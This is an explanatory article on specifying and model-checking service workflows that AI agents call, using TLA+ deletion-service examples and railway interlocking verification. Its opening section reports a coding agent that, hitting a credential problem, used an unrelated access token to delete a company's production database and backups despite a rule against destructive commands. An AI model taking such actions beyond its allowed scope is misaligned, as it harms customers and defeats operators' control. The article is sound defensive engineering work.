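# Formal specification and model checking of workflow interfaces used by AI agents

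## What is being verified, and why is testing not enough?

Formal specification means describing in mathematical notation what a system may do. Model checking automatically searches every state that such a description allows for one that breaks a stated rule. Railway signalling engineers and cloud providers have used both for years, but their use on interfaces for AI agents is recent. An agent is a program in which a language model chooses which tools or interfaces to call, and in what order. Some services let agents carry out a dangerous operation only through a fixed sequence of steps, such as a snapshot before a deletion. The workflow state machine is the part of the service that records how far the operation has gone and determines which calls may come next. An operator would like to know whether it rejects every unsafe order of calls, even when many agents act at once and some send the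 same call twice.

### A deletion that nothing held back

PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms, kept its production database on the cloud platform Railway. On April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted that database and its backups in nine seconds with a single call, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Rental firms lost reservations and new sign-ups, and some could not find records for people who had come to pick up their cars.

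Financial Express' *‘AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing’* quotes a long account published by the founder, Jer Crane. During a routine task, the agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. It found an access token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it gave access to Railway's whole programming interface (API), including deletions. The API did not require confirmation.

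Railway's own account describes the same mechanics. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab describes the API's long-standing contract as "you authenticate, you call a mutation, the mutation runs", where a mutation is a call that changes something. The token was valid, so the API ran the deletion as it would have for any deployment script. Railway's web dashboard already delayed volume deletions for 48 hours, during which a user could undo them, but the API performed the same operation without the delay. A check of the dashboard alone would therefore have found nothing wrong. Railway has since added the 48-hour delay to API deletions.

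Reports differ on the damage. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the latest restore point was months old and some data could not be fully recovered. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reports that Railway restored the data, apparently in full, and Crane confirmed the recovery, so Techzine's account looks out of date.

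This was a simple fault involving one call from one agent. A single API test that tried to delete a volume and checked whether anything blocked the deletion would have exposed the missing rule. Problems with testing begin once the rule exists and several callers use the API at the same time.

### A service with three operations

Suppose a service has three operations. Write changes the content of a database, Snapshot stores a copy of that content somewhere else, and Delete erases the database. The service may delete a database only if the latest snapshot holds its current version. The copy has to be stored somewhere else because a snapshot that is erased with the database can't be used to restore it. According to Crane, Railway kept a volume's backups inside the volume itself.

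The state of this service consists of the current version number, the version number of the latest snapshot, and whether the database still exists. One possible state is "version 7, snapshot of version 6, database exists". A transition is a change from one state to the next. From the example state, Write changes the current version to 8, while Snapshot leaves the current version at 7 and updates the snapshot to version 7.

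Each operation has a guard, a condition that must be true for the call to take effect. Write and Snapshot require that the database exists. Delete also requires that the two numbers are equal. When the database is at version 7 and the snapshot is of version 6, the guard of Delete is false, so the service refuses the call, returning an error and leaving the state unchanged. The agent can then take a snapshot and send the same Delete again, which succeeds.

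An invariant is a condition that holds in every state the system can reach. The invariant that matters here is that if the database no longer exists, the latest snapshot holds its last version. The guard of Delete sounds similar, but the service checks it only at one moment, during one call. Verification must determine whether the guards are enough to ensure that the invariant holds in every reachable state.

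A safety property states that something bad never happens, and invariants are the most common kind. A safety property can also forbid a step from one state to another, as Vanlightly points out in *A primer on formal verification and TLA+* (TLA+ is a mathematical language for specifying systems as state machines). For the deletion service, "the version number never goes down" is such a rule, because finding a violation requires comparing two states.

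A service that refuses every Delete satisfies the safety invariant but is useless, so the specification also needs liveness properties, which state that something good eventually happens. An example is "an agent that keeps taking snapshots and asking for deletion eventually gets it". The deletion service does not have this property. If a second agent keeps writing, and each write lands after the first agent's Snapshot and before its Delete, the snapshot is always one version behind. The service then refuses the deletion forever without doing anything unsafe. As Vanlightly notes, no individual state can reveal a liveness failure, because the good thing might still happen later, so finding one requires examining a whole run.

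### Counting the orders

So far we have treated each operation as a single step, but in a real service it takes several. Suppose Delete checks the token, queries the database, tests the guard, and then erases. Suppose Write checks the token, queries the database, stores the new version, and replies. Each caller's steps run in order, but the service may switch from one caller to the other at any point. An interleaving is one possible order of the steps of several callers.

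When two callers take four steps each, an interleaving is determined by which four of the eight positions go to the first caller, so there are 8!/(4!·4!) = 70 interleavings. For *k* callers with *n* steps each, the number is (*kn*)!/(*n*!)^*k*. Three callers with four steps each have 12!/(4!·4!·4!) = 34,650 interleavings, and four have 63,063,000. The number also grows, though more slowly, when each caller takes only one step. The online guide Learn TLA+ gives 24 orders for four such callers and 120 for five.

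Of the 70 interleavings, 20 lose data. Suppose the database is at version 7 and a snapshot of that version exists. Delete tests its guard and finds it true, Write stores version 8, and then Delete erases the database, leaving no copy of version 8. This happens whenever the write falls between the test and the erasure. Before the write, the writer's first two steps can interleave with the deleter's first three in 10 ways. After it, the erasure and the writer's reply can occur in either order, which gives the 20 unsafe interleavings. If a third caller takes the snapshot, and the existing snapshot is stale at the start, data is lost only when the snapshot, test, write and erasure happen in that order. This order occurs in 3,480 of the 34,650 interleavings, about one in ten.

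Given those shares, a few dozen tests would be enough if all orders were equally likely, but in practice they are far from it. A typical test sends one request and waits for the answer before sending the next, which exercises only 2 of the 70 orders. Both are harmless because the service refuses the second request, whether it is a Delete with a stale snapshot or a Write that follows a Delete. Tests that send both requests together do better, but they depend on the timing of the machine, and the gap between the service's check and the erasure may last a fraction of a millisecond. If a write falls into that gap once in a million runs, a thousand test runs have about one chance in a thousand of catching the fault, while a service that handles a million such pairs a day can be expected to lose data about once a day.

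An outage at Amazon Web Services in October 2025 involved the same gap as the one between the deletion service's guard and its erasure, though in ordinary automation with no AI agents. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to redundant processes that write the network addresses of the database service DynamoDB. Before applying a plan of addresses, each process checked once that its plan was newer than the one in force. One process passed the check and then ran into unusually long delays. Meanwhile, a second process applied a much newer plan and began to clean up old ones. The delayed process, relying on its outdated check, overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the clean-up then deleted that plan because of its age. This removed all addresses for DynamoDB's regional endpoint. DynamoDB had increased errors for almost three hours, and the effects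 on other services lasted into the following afternoon. AWS calls the fault a latent race condition, meaning that it was already in the system but caused a failure only when the processes ran with particular timing.

Steps that don't affect the fault can be left out of the count. The newsletter Computer Things calculates that three callers with four steps each have about 35,000 possible interleavings, but only 90 if just two of each caller's steps interact with anything outside it. In the deletion service, the token checks, look-ups and replies don't affect the fault. Without them, Delete has two steps, the test and the erasure, and Write has one. That leaves three possible orders, and data is lost when the write falls between the test and the erasure. Choosing what to leave out is a large part of modelling, and omitting the wrong step can hide the fault. A model that treats the test and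 the erasure as one step, when the code does them separately, would miss this data loss.

### Testing, model checking and proof

The great strength of testing is that it runs the real code, so any fault it reveals is in the product rather than in a description of it. But a thousand passing runs are evidence only about those runs, and the engineer seldom knows which interleavings they covered.

Model checking covers all runs of a finite model. This can be feasible even when there are 63 million possible orders, because different orders often lead to the same state and a model checker needs to examine each state only once. Vanlightly's small example, with two counters that each go up to 2, has six paths but only nine states. If a state records only each caller's progress, two callers with four steps each have 5 × 5 = 25 states and 70 interleavings, while three callers have 125 states and 34,650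 interleavings. The version and snapshot numbers add more states, and according to Vanlightly, real specifications can have billions or even trillions of states and take days to check. TLC, the best-known model checker for TLA+, will still find the lost version 8 almost at once, however rarely it occurs in operation, because the search does not depend on how likely each run is.

A clean model-checking result has two limits. First, the model must be finite, so somebody has to fix the number of agents and the highest version number. A clean result for two agents and five versions strictly applies only within those bounds. Second, the model describes the design, so checking it can't show whether the code differs from that design.

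A proof removes the first limit. It covers all runs of any size because it is based on the rules rather than a list of states. The proof for the deletion service is short, provided that the service tests the guard and erases the database in one indivisible step. The invariant holds at the start because the database exists. Write and Snapshot cannot break it because they leave the database in existence. Delete takes effect only when the two numbers are equal, and neither can change afterwards because the guards of Write and Snapshot are then false. This argument holds for any number of agents. If the test and the erasure are separate steps, the proof fails at the erasure because the test result may be out of date by then. Proofs are hard for larger systems. Vanlightly has found them considerably harder than model checking, so he uses model checking instead. A proof about the design, like a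 model check, also leaves the code unexamined.

### The service's rules are the object, not the language model

None of this describes how the agent behaves. That is deliberate, because a proof would need a list of rules that a language model's next call is certain to obey, and nobody has one. The PocketOS agent worked under written rules, one of which, as Financial Express quotes it, forbade destructive and irreversible git commands (git is a version-control tool for code) unless the user asked for them. The rule did not name database volumes, but its purpose was plain enough, and the agent afterwards produced text citing it as one it had broken. One incident cannot establish how often agents break such rules, but the frequency hardly matters for verification. Techzine concludes that rules in prompts and configurations are not enforceable controls, and that the limits have to sit in the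 API and the infrastructure.

To get around this, we can model the agent as an arbitrary caller, a client that may send any call at any time. If the invariant holds for that client, it also holds for a careful agent, a confused one, and a malicious script with a stolen token. Restricting the agent to predefined calls does not give the same guarantee, because calls such as Write, Snapshot and Delete can still be dangerous in certain orders. Abdelwahab is therefore too quick to infer that an agent cannot go rogue through Railway's server for connecting AI tools because the server offers only predefined tools.

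Because the model allows an arbitrary caller, the safety result holds whatever the agent does, but it covers only the order of operations. An agent that takes a fresh snapshot of the wrong database and then deletes it has satisfied every guard. The operator can restore the data, but customers are without their records until then. Permissions have to control which databases an agent may touch, because a rule about order cannot. Liveness cannot be proved without some assumption about the callers, since a caller that never asks for a snapshot will never get its deletion.

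## How does a model checker find an unsafe sequence?

An engineer first has to write the deletion service as a formula, because a model checker cannot work from an English description. *TLA⁺ is more than a DSL for breadth-first search* (2024) lists four things the search needs: the variables, their initial values, the actions that change them, and the invariants that should hold in every state. All four fit on one page for the deletion service.

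### The service as a specification

The specification below has one database and allows one write to it. It splits Delete into Check, which tests the guard, and Remove, which performs the erasure.

```
---------------- MODULE Deletion ----------------
CONSTANT none
VARIABLES ver, snap, cleared, gone
vars == <<ver, snap, cleared, gone>>

Init == /\ ver = 0
        /\ snap = none
        /\ cleared = FALSE
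        /\ gone = FALSE

Write == /\ ~gone
         /\ ver = 0
         /\ ver' = 1
         /\ UNCHANGED <<snap, cleared, gone>>

Snapshot == /\ ~gone
            /\ snap' = ver
            /\ UNCHANGED <<ver, cleared, gone>>

Check == /\ ~gone
         /\ snap = ver
         /\ cleared' = TRUE
         /\ UNCHANGED <<ver, snap, gone>>

Remove == /\ ~gone
          /\ cleared
          /\ gone' = TRUE
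          /\ UNCHANGED <<ver, snap, cleared>>

Next == Write \/ Snapshot \/ Check \/ Remove
Spec == Init /\ [][Next]_vars

Safe == gone => snap = ver
=================================================
```

The sign `==` introduces a definition, `/\` means "and", `\/` means "or", and `~` means "not". A column of lines that begin with `/\` is true when every line in it is true.

The `VARIABLES` line names the four parts of the state, and `vars` is shorthand for all four. `ver` is the current version of the database, which is 0 or 1. `snap` is the version in the latest snapshot, which is 0 or 1, or `none` if there is no snapshot yet. `cleared` becomes true when a Delete call passes its guard, and `gone` becomes true when the service erases the database. `none` is a constant rather than the string "none" because TLC reports an error when it compares a string with a number.

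`Init` describes the starting state: version 0, no snapshot, no call cleared, and the database in place.

Write, Snapshot, Check and Remove are actions, which are formulas relating the state before a step to the state after it. A plain variable refers to the state before, and a primed variable, such as `ver'`, refers to the state after. In Write, the lines `~gone` and `ver = 0` have no primes, so they form the guard, and `ver' = 1` gives the effect. `UNCHANGED` lists the variables that keep their values. An action must mention these variables because it is a condition on two states, not an instruction to a computer, as Merz (2025) points out in *Specifying and Verifying Algorithms in TLA+*. If Write left `gone` out of `UNCHANGED`, the formula would allow `gone` to have any value after the write.

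Remove requires a cleared call, but it does not compare the two version numbers again. All four guards include `~gone`, so no call succeeds once the database is gone.

`Next` joins the four actions with "or", so a step satisfies `Next` if it is any one of them. `Spec` requires a run to start in a state that satisfies `Init`, and every step to either satisfy `Next` or change nothing. The box `[]` means "always". A refused call changes nothing, so the specification needs no separate action for it.

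`Safe` is the invariant, with `=>` for "implies": if the database has gone, the latest snapshot holds its last version.

A separate configuration file selects what TLC should check:

```
SPECIFICATION Spec
CONSTANT none = none
INVARIANT Safe
CHECK_DEADLOCK FALSE
```

The second line makes `none` a value that differs from every number. The last line turns off the check for deadlocks, which are states with no possible next step. No step is possible after the database is deleted, but here that is a proper end to the run.

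### The search, level by level

*Model Checking TLA+ Specifications* (Yu, Manolios and Lamport, 1999) describes how TLC explores such a model. TLC keeps a set of the states it has seen and a queue of states whose successors it has not yet examined. It takes the state at the front of the queue, works out every state that one action can lead to, and tests the invariant in each one it has not seen before. If the invariant holds, TLC records the new state with a pointer to its predecessor and puts it at the back of the queue. The search ends when the invariant fails or the queue is empty.

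Because new states go to the back of the queue, TLC searches breadth-first, reaching every state one step from the start before any state two steps away. For the deletion service, it reaches 11 states, numbered here in the order TLC finds them if it tries the actions in the order `Next` lists them.

| State | Steps from start | ver | snap | cleared | gone | First reached by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
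| 1 | 0 | 0 | none | no | no | start |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | none | no | no | Write from 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no | no | Snapshot from 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | no | no | Snapshot from 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no | no | Write from 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | yes | no | Check from 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | yes | no | Check from 4 |
| 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 | yes | no | Write from 6 |
| 9 | 3 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | Remove from 6 |
| 10 | 4 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | Remove from 7 |
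| 11 | 4 | 1 | 0 | yes | yes | Remove from 8; violates Safe |

In state 1, only Write and Snapshot are possible, and they lead to states 2 and 3. Check can't run because there is no snapshot, and Remove can't run because no call has been cleared.

From state 2, Snapshot leads to state 4. From state 3, Write makes the snapshot stale (state 5), while Check clears a deletion (state 6). Another Snapshot in state 3 would copy version 0 again, so it adds no new state.

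At the next level, Check leads from state 4 to state 7. In state 5, the service rejects Check, and Snapshot leads to state 4, which TLC has already visited. From state 6, Remove leads to state 9, a proper deletion, and Write leads to state 8, where the database is at version 1, the snapshot is still of version 0, and the deletion is still cleared.

At the last level, Remove leads from state 7 to state 10, another proper deletion. From state 8, Snapshot would fix the problem by leading to state 7, but Remove is also possible and leads to state 11, where the database is gone and no copy of version 1 exists. `Safe` is false there, so TLC follows the pointers back through states 8, 6, 3 and 1 and prints the counterexample: Snapshot, Check, Write, Remove.

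Breadth-first search finds the shortest counterexample, although Yu and colleagues say this is guaranteed only when TLC runs on a single thread. A short trace helps because an engineer has to read it to work out what went wrong.

Counting by cases confirms the total. The variables allow 2 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 24 combinations, but a snapshot can never be newer than the database. Before any call is cleared, five pairs of `ver` and `snap` are therefore possible: version 0 with no snapshot or snapshot 0, and version 1 with no snapshot, snapshot 0 or snapshot 1. Once a call is cleared, a snapshot must exist, so three pairs remain. The same three are possible after removal, so the total is 5 + 3 + 3 = 11.

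TLC normally stops at the first violation. *AgentRFC* (2026), which checks protocols for AI agents, therefore runs TLC separately for each of its 11 invariants, so that a violation of one doesn't keep TLC from checking the others.

A counterexample may come from a mistake in the specification instead of the design. Lamport, Matthews and colleagues report in *Specifying and Verifying Systems With TLA+* that work on a protocol for the EV7 processor uncovered about 70 errors in the specification, about 90% of them with TLC. Most arose when an engineer translated the informal description into TLA+. After much work on the specification, the project found five errors in the design or its implementation, one directly with TLC and four by feeding TLC's error traces into a hardware simulator.

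### Checking and deleting in one step

The repair is to make the test and the removal a single action. The variable `cleared` then has no purpose and disappears from the specification, and Delete replaces Check and Remove:

```
Delete == /\ ~gone
          /\ snap = ver
          /\ gone' = TRUE
          /\ UNCHANGED <<ver, snap>>

Next == Write \/ Snapshot \/ Delete
```

A step in TLA+ is atomic, meaning that no other step can come between its guard and its effect. TLC now finds seven states.

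| State | Steps from start | ver | snap | gone | First reached by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | none | no | start |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | none | no | Write from 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no | Snapshot from 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | no | Snapshot from 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | no | Write from 3 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 0 | yes | Delete from 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 1 | yes | Delete from 4 |

The same five pairs are possible while the database exists. Delete can follow only the two pairs with equal numbers, so there are 5 + 2 = 7 states. The two states without a database satisfy `Safe`. In state 5, where the snapshot is stale, the service rejects Delete. TLC empties the queue and reports no error.

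Adding a second test just before the removal would not have been enough. With a Recheck step between Check and Remove, the shortest counterexample grows from four steps to five: Snapshot, Check, Recheck, Write, Remove. *Atomic Decision Boundaries* (Fernandez, 2026) makes this point about systems that decide whether an AI agent may act. It proves that if the decision and its execution are separate steps, and other processes may act between them, some run executes an action that is no longer permissible. The theorem follows almost directly from its assumptions, which already include interference between the two steps.

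A service can close the gap between testing a guard and carrying out the effect by holding a lock from before the test until after the effect, or by putting both in one database transaction. The lock or transaction must cover everything the guard depends on. If Delete calls take a lock but Write calls don't, the four-step counterexample remains. A policy engine such as Open Policy Agent leaves the same gap, even if every verdict is correct when given, because another program acts on the verdict afterwards.

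Security researchers call this kind of fault "time of check to time of use". Agents add a further delay between check and use, because an agent may read that the snapshot is current and send Delete only after the language model has produced its next output. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 66 tasks to study such faults. Its three countermeasures together reduced the share of vulnerable runs only from 12% to 8%. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines a similar gap in agents that operate a web browser, where the page can change after the agent chooses a button but before it clicks. The agent's delay does not threaten the deletion service's invariant, because the service checks the guard at the moment of removal and refuses a Delete based on outdated information.

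### Any call at any time

The TLA+ specification represents the arbitrary caller by leaving agents out. `Next` allows Write, Snapshot and Delete in every state where their guards hold, regardless of who sent the call or why. Agents can therefore send any calls in any order, and each call will either follow a step that TLC has explored or leave the state unchanged.

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) states the same principle for an agent's tools. A model of a tool may be coarse and include states that never occur, as long as it includes every state that does. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, concludes that formal methods can verify the deterministic controls around an AI model's open-ended reasoning, but not the reasoning itself.

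A coarse model can produce a counterexample that no current agent would carry out, though this is a weak reason to ignore the counterexample if the service can delete databases. A coarse model can also make the search too large. Lamport and colleagues had this problem with multiprocessors based on Intel's Itanium processor. Other teams had designed some of the components, so the model had to describe them very abstractly, which allowed many more interleavings than any real machine would. Partly for this reason, TLC could not check instances large enough to give the engineers adequate confidence.

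The model of the deletion service omits the number of agents because the service treats all callers alike. Even in the two-step design, one `cleared` variable is enough for any number of pending deletions, since the first to reach Remove erases the database. A model of a service that records which agent holds a lock would need a variable for each agent, and results for any number of agents would require a proof. The deletion model also omits the case where an agent resends a request because the reply was lost.

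One assumption does remain, which is that every effect on the data passes through the service. Suppose that the storage system deletes old snapshots on a schedule. The specification then needs another action:

```
Expire == snap' = none /\ UNCHANGED <<ver, gone>>
```

With Expire in `Next`, TLC finds a three-step counterexample even in the repaired design: Snapshot, Delete, Expire. The guard worked, but the only remaining copy then expired. An administrator's account with direct access to the database would provide another way to bypass the guard, much as Railway's API bypassed the dashboard's delay. An engineer therefore has to list everything that can change the data, including scheduled jobs and consoles, before writing `Next`.

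### A service that refuses everything

If the guard of Delete were `FALSE`, TLC would still report no error. The invariant would hold vacuously, because the situation it describes would never arise.

This can easily happen by accident. If the author forgets to include Snapshot in `Next`, the repaired model has only two states, version 0 and version 1, both without a snapshot. The invariant holds in both. In a large specification, nobody would notice the omission from the result alone. Vanlightly (2024) writes in *Verifying Kafka transactions* that specification errors commonly make valid states unreachable without the author knowing, and that practitioners learn to distrust early success.

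Merz (2018), in *TLC fails to invalidate temporal invariant*, advises always looking at the number of distinct states and at TLC's coverage report, which shows how often each part of the specification took effect. He also recommends checking properties that ought to be false. For the deletion service, two such properties are:

```
NeverDeleted == ~gone
NeverDeletedAfterWrite == ~(gone /\ ver = 1)
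```

The author lists each one as an invariant in a separate run and expects TLC to refute it. For `NeverDeleted`, the counterexample is Snapshot, Delete. For `NeverDeletedAfterWrite`, it is Write, Snapshot, Delete. These counterexamples are desirable because they show legitimate deletions. If TLC reported no error, the service would be unable to do its job. Both runs are worth repeating whenever someone tightens a guard.

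These runs show that deletion is reachable from the initial state, but not that it stays reachable from every later state. Merz notes that TLA+ cannot express this stronger property directly. In this small model, it can be checked by going through the list of states. From each of the five states with a database, a Snapshot followed by a Delete succeeds if no write comes between them.

The small model can give a misleading answer about whether the deletion eventually happens. As described earlier, a second agent that keeps writing can make the service refuse the deletion forever. Suppose we use TLC to check whether the database is always deleted in the end, assuming weak fairness, which means that a Snapshot or Delete that stays possible will eventually happen. TLC would report success, because the model allows only one write, and after that write nothing can make a new snapshot stale. Allowing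 five or fifty writes would not help, since the interference would still stop at the limit. To expose the problem, the model has to let writing go on forever while keeping the number of states finite. For example, it could record only whether the snapshot is current, instead of tracking version numbers.

### State explosion and other tools

Few specifications have so few states that someone could list them by hand. If the repaired model allows versions 0 to *n*, it has (*n* + 1)(*n* + 6)/2 states: 7 for *n* = 1, 33 for *n* = 5, and 5,353 for *n* = 100. That growth is manageable, but adding independent databases multiplies the number of states, because every state of one can occur with every state of the others. With *n* = 1, two databases have 7² = 49 states, five have 16,807, and ten have about 282 million. This growth in reachable states as components are added is called state explosion,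 and it limits what a model checker can cover.

Lamport and colleagues describe how users can reduce the number of states by telling TLC that certain components are interchangeable. TLC then treats states as the same if they differ only in which component is which. For ten identical databases, this leaves 8,008 states. If the databases are independent, modeling just one is better still, because they cannot affect one another. This doesn't work if they share something, such as a limit on how many deletions may run at once.

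In the EV7 project, the largest instances that TLC could check had only three processors, one cache line and two data values, yet they had about 12 million reachable states. The search originally took several days, and improvements to TLC later cut it to a few hours. The same group had found an error in an earlier protocol, for the EV6 processor, while writing a proof by hand. The simplest scenario that produced the error needed four processors, two memory locations and more than 15 messages, and the group believed that a model checker could not have searched an instance large enough to find it.

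Engineers can also use other languages and tools. PlusCal looks more like ordinary program code and translates into TLA+. It treats everything between two labels as one atomic step, so a label between the test and the removal would bring back the lost write. Spin is another model checker that searches states one by one, using the language Promela to describe processes that run concurrently. In P, programmers describe a system as state machines that send each other events, and a checker explores different orders in which those events can arrive. Apalache reads TLA+ but uses a constraint solver, instead of listing states, to look for a violation within a chosen number of steps. The default is 10, which would be enough to find the four-step loss here.

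## How do railways verify interlocking tables?

The railway interlocking is a much older counterpart to the guard of Delete. To let a train through a station, a signaller requests a route, which is a path from one signal to the next, and the interlocking grants or refuses the request. According to *Driving Efficiency & Resilience to Human Error*, a fundamental role of the interlocking is to prevent the signaller from setting conflicting routes. The earliest interlockings did this through the levers that worked the points, the movable rails that guide a train from one track to another. The signaller resembles the arbitrary caller because any request may come at any time, so safety depends on the interlocking refusing the unsafe ones.

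Each row of an interlocking table, also called a control table, lists the conditions for one route and is in effect that route's guard. Vanit-Anunchai (2014) writes in *Experience using Coloured Petri Nets to Model Railway Interlocking Tables* that the table also serves as a legal agreement between the railway and its contractors. Signal engineers at the State Railway of Thailand used to check these tables by hand, which was slow and prone to errors.

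### One row

Panthong is a double-track station in Thailand. Its route 3-3(3) takes a train from signal 3-3 to signal 17. The route's row in the interlocking table refers to sections, which are stretches of track where an electrical detector shows whether a train is present.

| Part of the row | Entry for route 3-3(3) | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting routes | 16(2), 32(2), 3-3(1), 3-3(2), 18, 4-4(3) | The interlocking refuses the route while any of these is set |
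| Points on the route | 101 normal | The interlocking locks them in the straight-ahead position |
| Sections clear | Eight sections, from 3-3T to 17T | No train stands in the way |
| Approach locking | 3-1T | Once a train is in this section, just before the signal, the signaller can't cancel the route in the normal way |
| Release | First five sections clear, 18T occupied and then clear, 63T occupied | The train has passed, so other routes may use the track |
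| Flank protection | 102 normal | The interlocking also locks these points, which lie off the route |

Flank protection covers the case where a driver fails to stop. A train on route 3-3(3) could run past signal 17 at red and hit a train on another route at points 102. Locking those points in the normal position prevents the signaller from setting that other route.

### Two routes over one set of points

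For example, a single line might have a siding where one train can wait while another passes. From west to east, the sections are A, B, P, C and D. Section P contains the points, which lead to C in their normal position and to the siding in their reverse position.

```
   A  |1|  B ---- P ---- C  |2|  D
                   \
                    siding
```

Train 1 waits in A at signal 1, and train 2 waits in D at signal 2. Route 1 takes train 1 east to C, and route 2 takes train 2 west to B. These are the correct rows, without the siding's own routes and without approach locking or flank protection:

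| Route | Conflicting routes | Points | Sections clear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, from A to C | 2 | P normal | B, P, C |
| 2, from D to B | 1 | P normal | B, P, C |

In this simplified interlocking, the conditions in a row have to hold only at the moment when the signaller sets the route. Now suppose that the author of the table forgets the conflicting route in the second row. A breadth-first checker looking for two trains in the same section would report a counterexample of six steps:

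| Step | Event | Train 1 | Train 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Start | A | D |
| 1 | Signaller sets route 1 | A | D |
| 2 | Signaller sets route 2 | A | D |
| 3 | Train 1 passes signal 1 | B | D |
| 4 | Train 2 passes signal 2 | B | C |
| 5 | Train 1 reaches the points | P | C |
| 6 | Train 2 reaches the points | P | P |

The fault is at step 2. The three sections are still clear because train 1 hasn't moved, and the points are already in the right position, so nothing in the faulty row stops route 2.

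Two obvious tests would not reveal the missing entry. If the tester sets route 2 first and then requests route 1, the interlocking refuses because the first row is intact. If the tester sets route 1 and lets train 1 move before requesting route 2, the interlocking refuses because a section is occupied. The error appears only if the tester sets route 1 and then requests route 2 before any train moves.

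The same omission would be harmless if route 2 needed the points in reverse. Route 1 would already have locked them in normal, so the interlocking would block route 2 and the checker would find no collision. The table would still contain the mistake, which could become dangerous if the points entry later changed.

The correct rows prevent the collision but not a standstill. If the signaller sends train 1 to C, it ends up facing train 2 in D, and neither can go on. The signaller should send train 1 into the siding first. Vanit-Anunchai calls such a state a safe deadlock because no trains collide.

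### From table to model

A model checker needs an executable version of the interlocking table and a model of how trains move. *Verification of railway interlocking systems* (Busard, Cappart and colleagues, 2015) describes a full pipeline for Namêche, a Belgian station with 14 routes. A program translates the station's application data, which contain the same kind of conditions as an interlocking table, into a model for the checker NuSMV. A second model describes how two trains can move over the track. The team then writes the safety properties, combines them with the two models and runs NuSMV.

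The train model comes from the track plan, not the application data. If it came from the data, any missing piece of track or wrong connection there would also appear in the train model, and the check could miss the error. For the same reason, the team wrote the properties by hand from the plan.

Three of these properties rule out accidents directly: two trains never occupy the same section, no train enters points that are set against it, and points never move while a train is on them. Other properties concern individual routes and points, such as the requirement that two incompatible routes are never set together. These help engineers locate a fault, because a trace that ends in a collision doesn't show which line of data caused it.

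To test the pipeline, Busard and colleagues put errors into the data. Assigning the wrong lock to one set of points let the points move under a train, and leaving out the lock on one part of a route caused a head-on collision. NuSMV found both errors. It checked the 132 invariants in under 15 minutes, but seven properties in temporal logic, which can relate a state to later ones, took about 100 hours. Their own algorithms reduced that to 10 hours. These times are for a small station with two trains and drivers who always obey signals.

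In Thailand, Vanit-Anunchai started from the spreadsheets that contractors submit. A program converts them into functions for a coloured Petri net, a graphical model in which tokens carrying data move between places to represent trains, points and signals. Tokens also hold the station layout, so a new station can be modelled by changing the data without redrawing the diagram. The checker generates the reachable states and searches them for a token in a place that represents an accident.

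In the six starting situations that Vanit-Anunchai reports for Panthong, the search found no collisions but found deadlocks. With four trains approaching and no train at the platforms, the model had 76,257 states, including seven end states in which nothing more could happen. In one, all trains had left, and in the other six, some were stuck. An earlier version of the model had 57 end states for another starting situation. Vanit-Anunchai reduced them to three by adding two habits of real signallers: setting a route only when a train is waiting for it, and cancelling a route that cannot be completed.

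Adding flank protection shrank the model for that situation from 187,016 states to 16, because routes that could previously be set together now excluded each other. Vanit-Anunchai found that the extra locks hid errors in the conflicting-route part of the table by making the dangerous states unreachable, much as the points lock would in the example above. He therefore recommends checking the table without flank protection first.

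Flank protection needs a different test, since a model in which drivers always obey signals never reaches the situation it is meant for. Vanit-Anunchai proposes removing a signal from the model so that a train runs past that point. A collision should then be possible only without flank protection. Finding that collision shows that the absence of one with flank protection is not vacuous, which is also the purpose of checking that a legitimate deletion is reachable.

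### Why locality helps

Early model checkers could handle only small railway networks because of state explosion, as ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues (2026) recount in *A History of Formal Methods in Railways*. Even without trains, a station with 30 sets of points, each in one of two positions and either locked or free, has 4³⁰ (about 10¹⁸) possible states.

Most properties depend on only a small part of the station. Whether one set of points can move under a train depends on those points, the section over them, and the routes that use them. If the points have four states, the section has two, and each of four routes is either set or not set, there are 4 × 2 × 2⁴ = 128 combinations. The guards of the four routes also depend on other parts of the station, which the checker can allow to take any value. A proof that the property holds is still valid, but some counterexamples may be impossible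 in practice. Ter Beek and colleagues call the part of the model that a property depends on its cone of influence.

A related approach divides the station into smaller interlockings and specifies what each may assume about its neighbours. *Verification of railway interlocking* (2016) reports that this made it possible to verify a medium-size interlocking, with the parts checked in parallel.

An overlap is a stretch of track beyond a red signal that the interlocking keeps free in case a train stops too late. Overlaps can connect points in parts of the layout that seem unrelated, so an engineer who divides the station by eye might separate points that need to be checked together. Software has similar long-range links, such as a shared limit on deletions across several databases.

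### Sampling instead of searching

*Verification of Interlocking Systems Using Statistical Model Checking* (Cappart, Limbrée and colleagues, 2016) uses simulation instead of exhaustive search to check Braine l'Alleud, a Belgian station with 32 routes. The simulator generates random traffic and checks the properties in each simulated day, which has 1,440 train movements and takes about 15 seconds to run. These runs are used to estimate how often a property fails.

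The team introduced six kinds of error into the data, and 100 simulated days were enough to detect each one. When a condition was missing from a route request, trains never collided, but points moved under a train every day. An unnecessary condition for releasing track caused no accidents and only left routes and track blocked, so checking safety properties alone would have missed it.

A simulation that finds no failures is harder to interpret. Cappart and colleagues calculate that 26,492 simulated days, or about five days of computing, are enough to estimate the failure rate to within one percentage point at 99% confidence. If none of those days contains a failure, we can calculate a tighter bound at the same confidence: the failure rate is below about one day in 5,750, or one day in nearly 16 years. That is still a poor guarantee against collisions, and it applies only to traffic like that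 in the simulator, where no train breaks down and no sensor fails. Simulation is good at finding errors in large stations, but it can't replace a proof that there are none.

### SafeCap: proof instead of search

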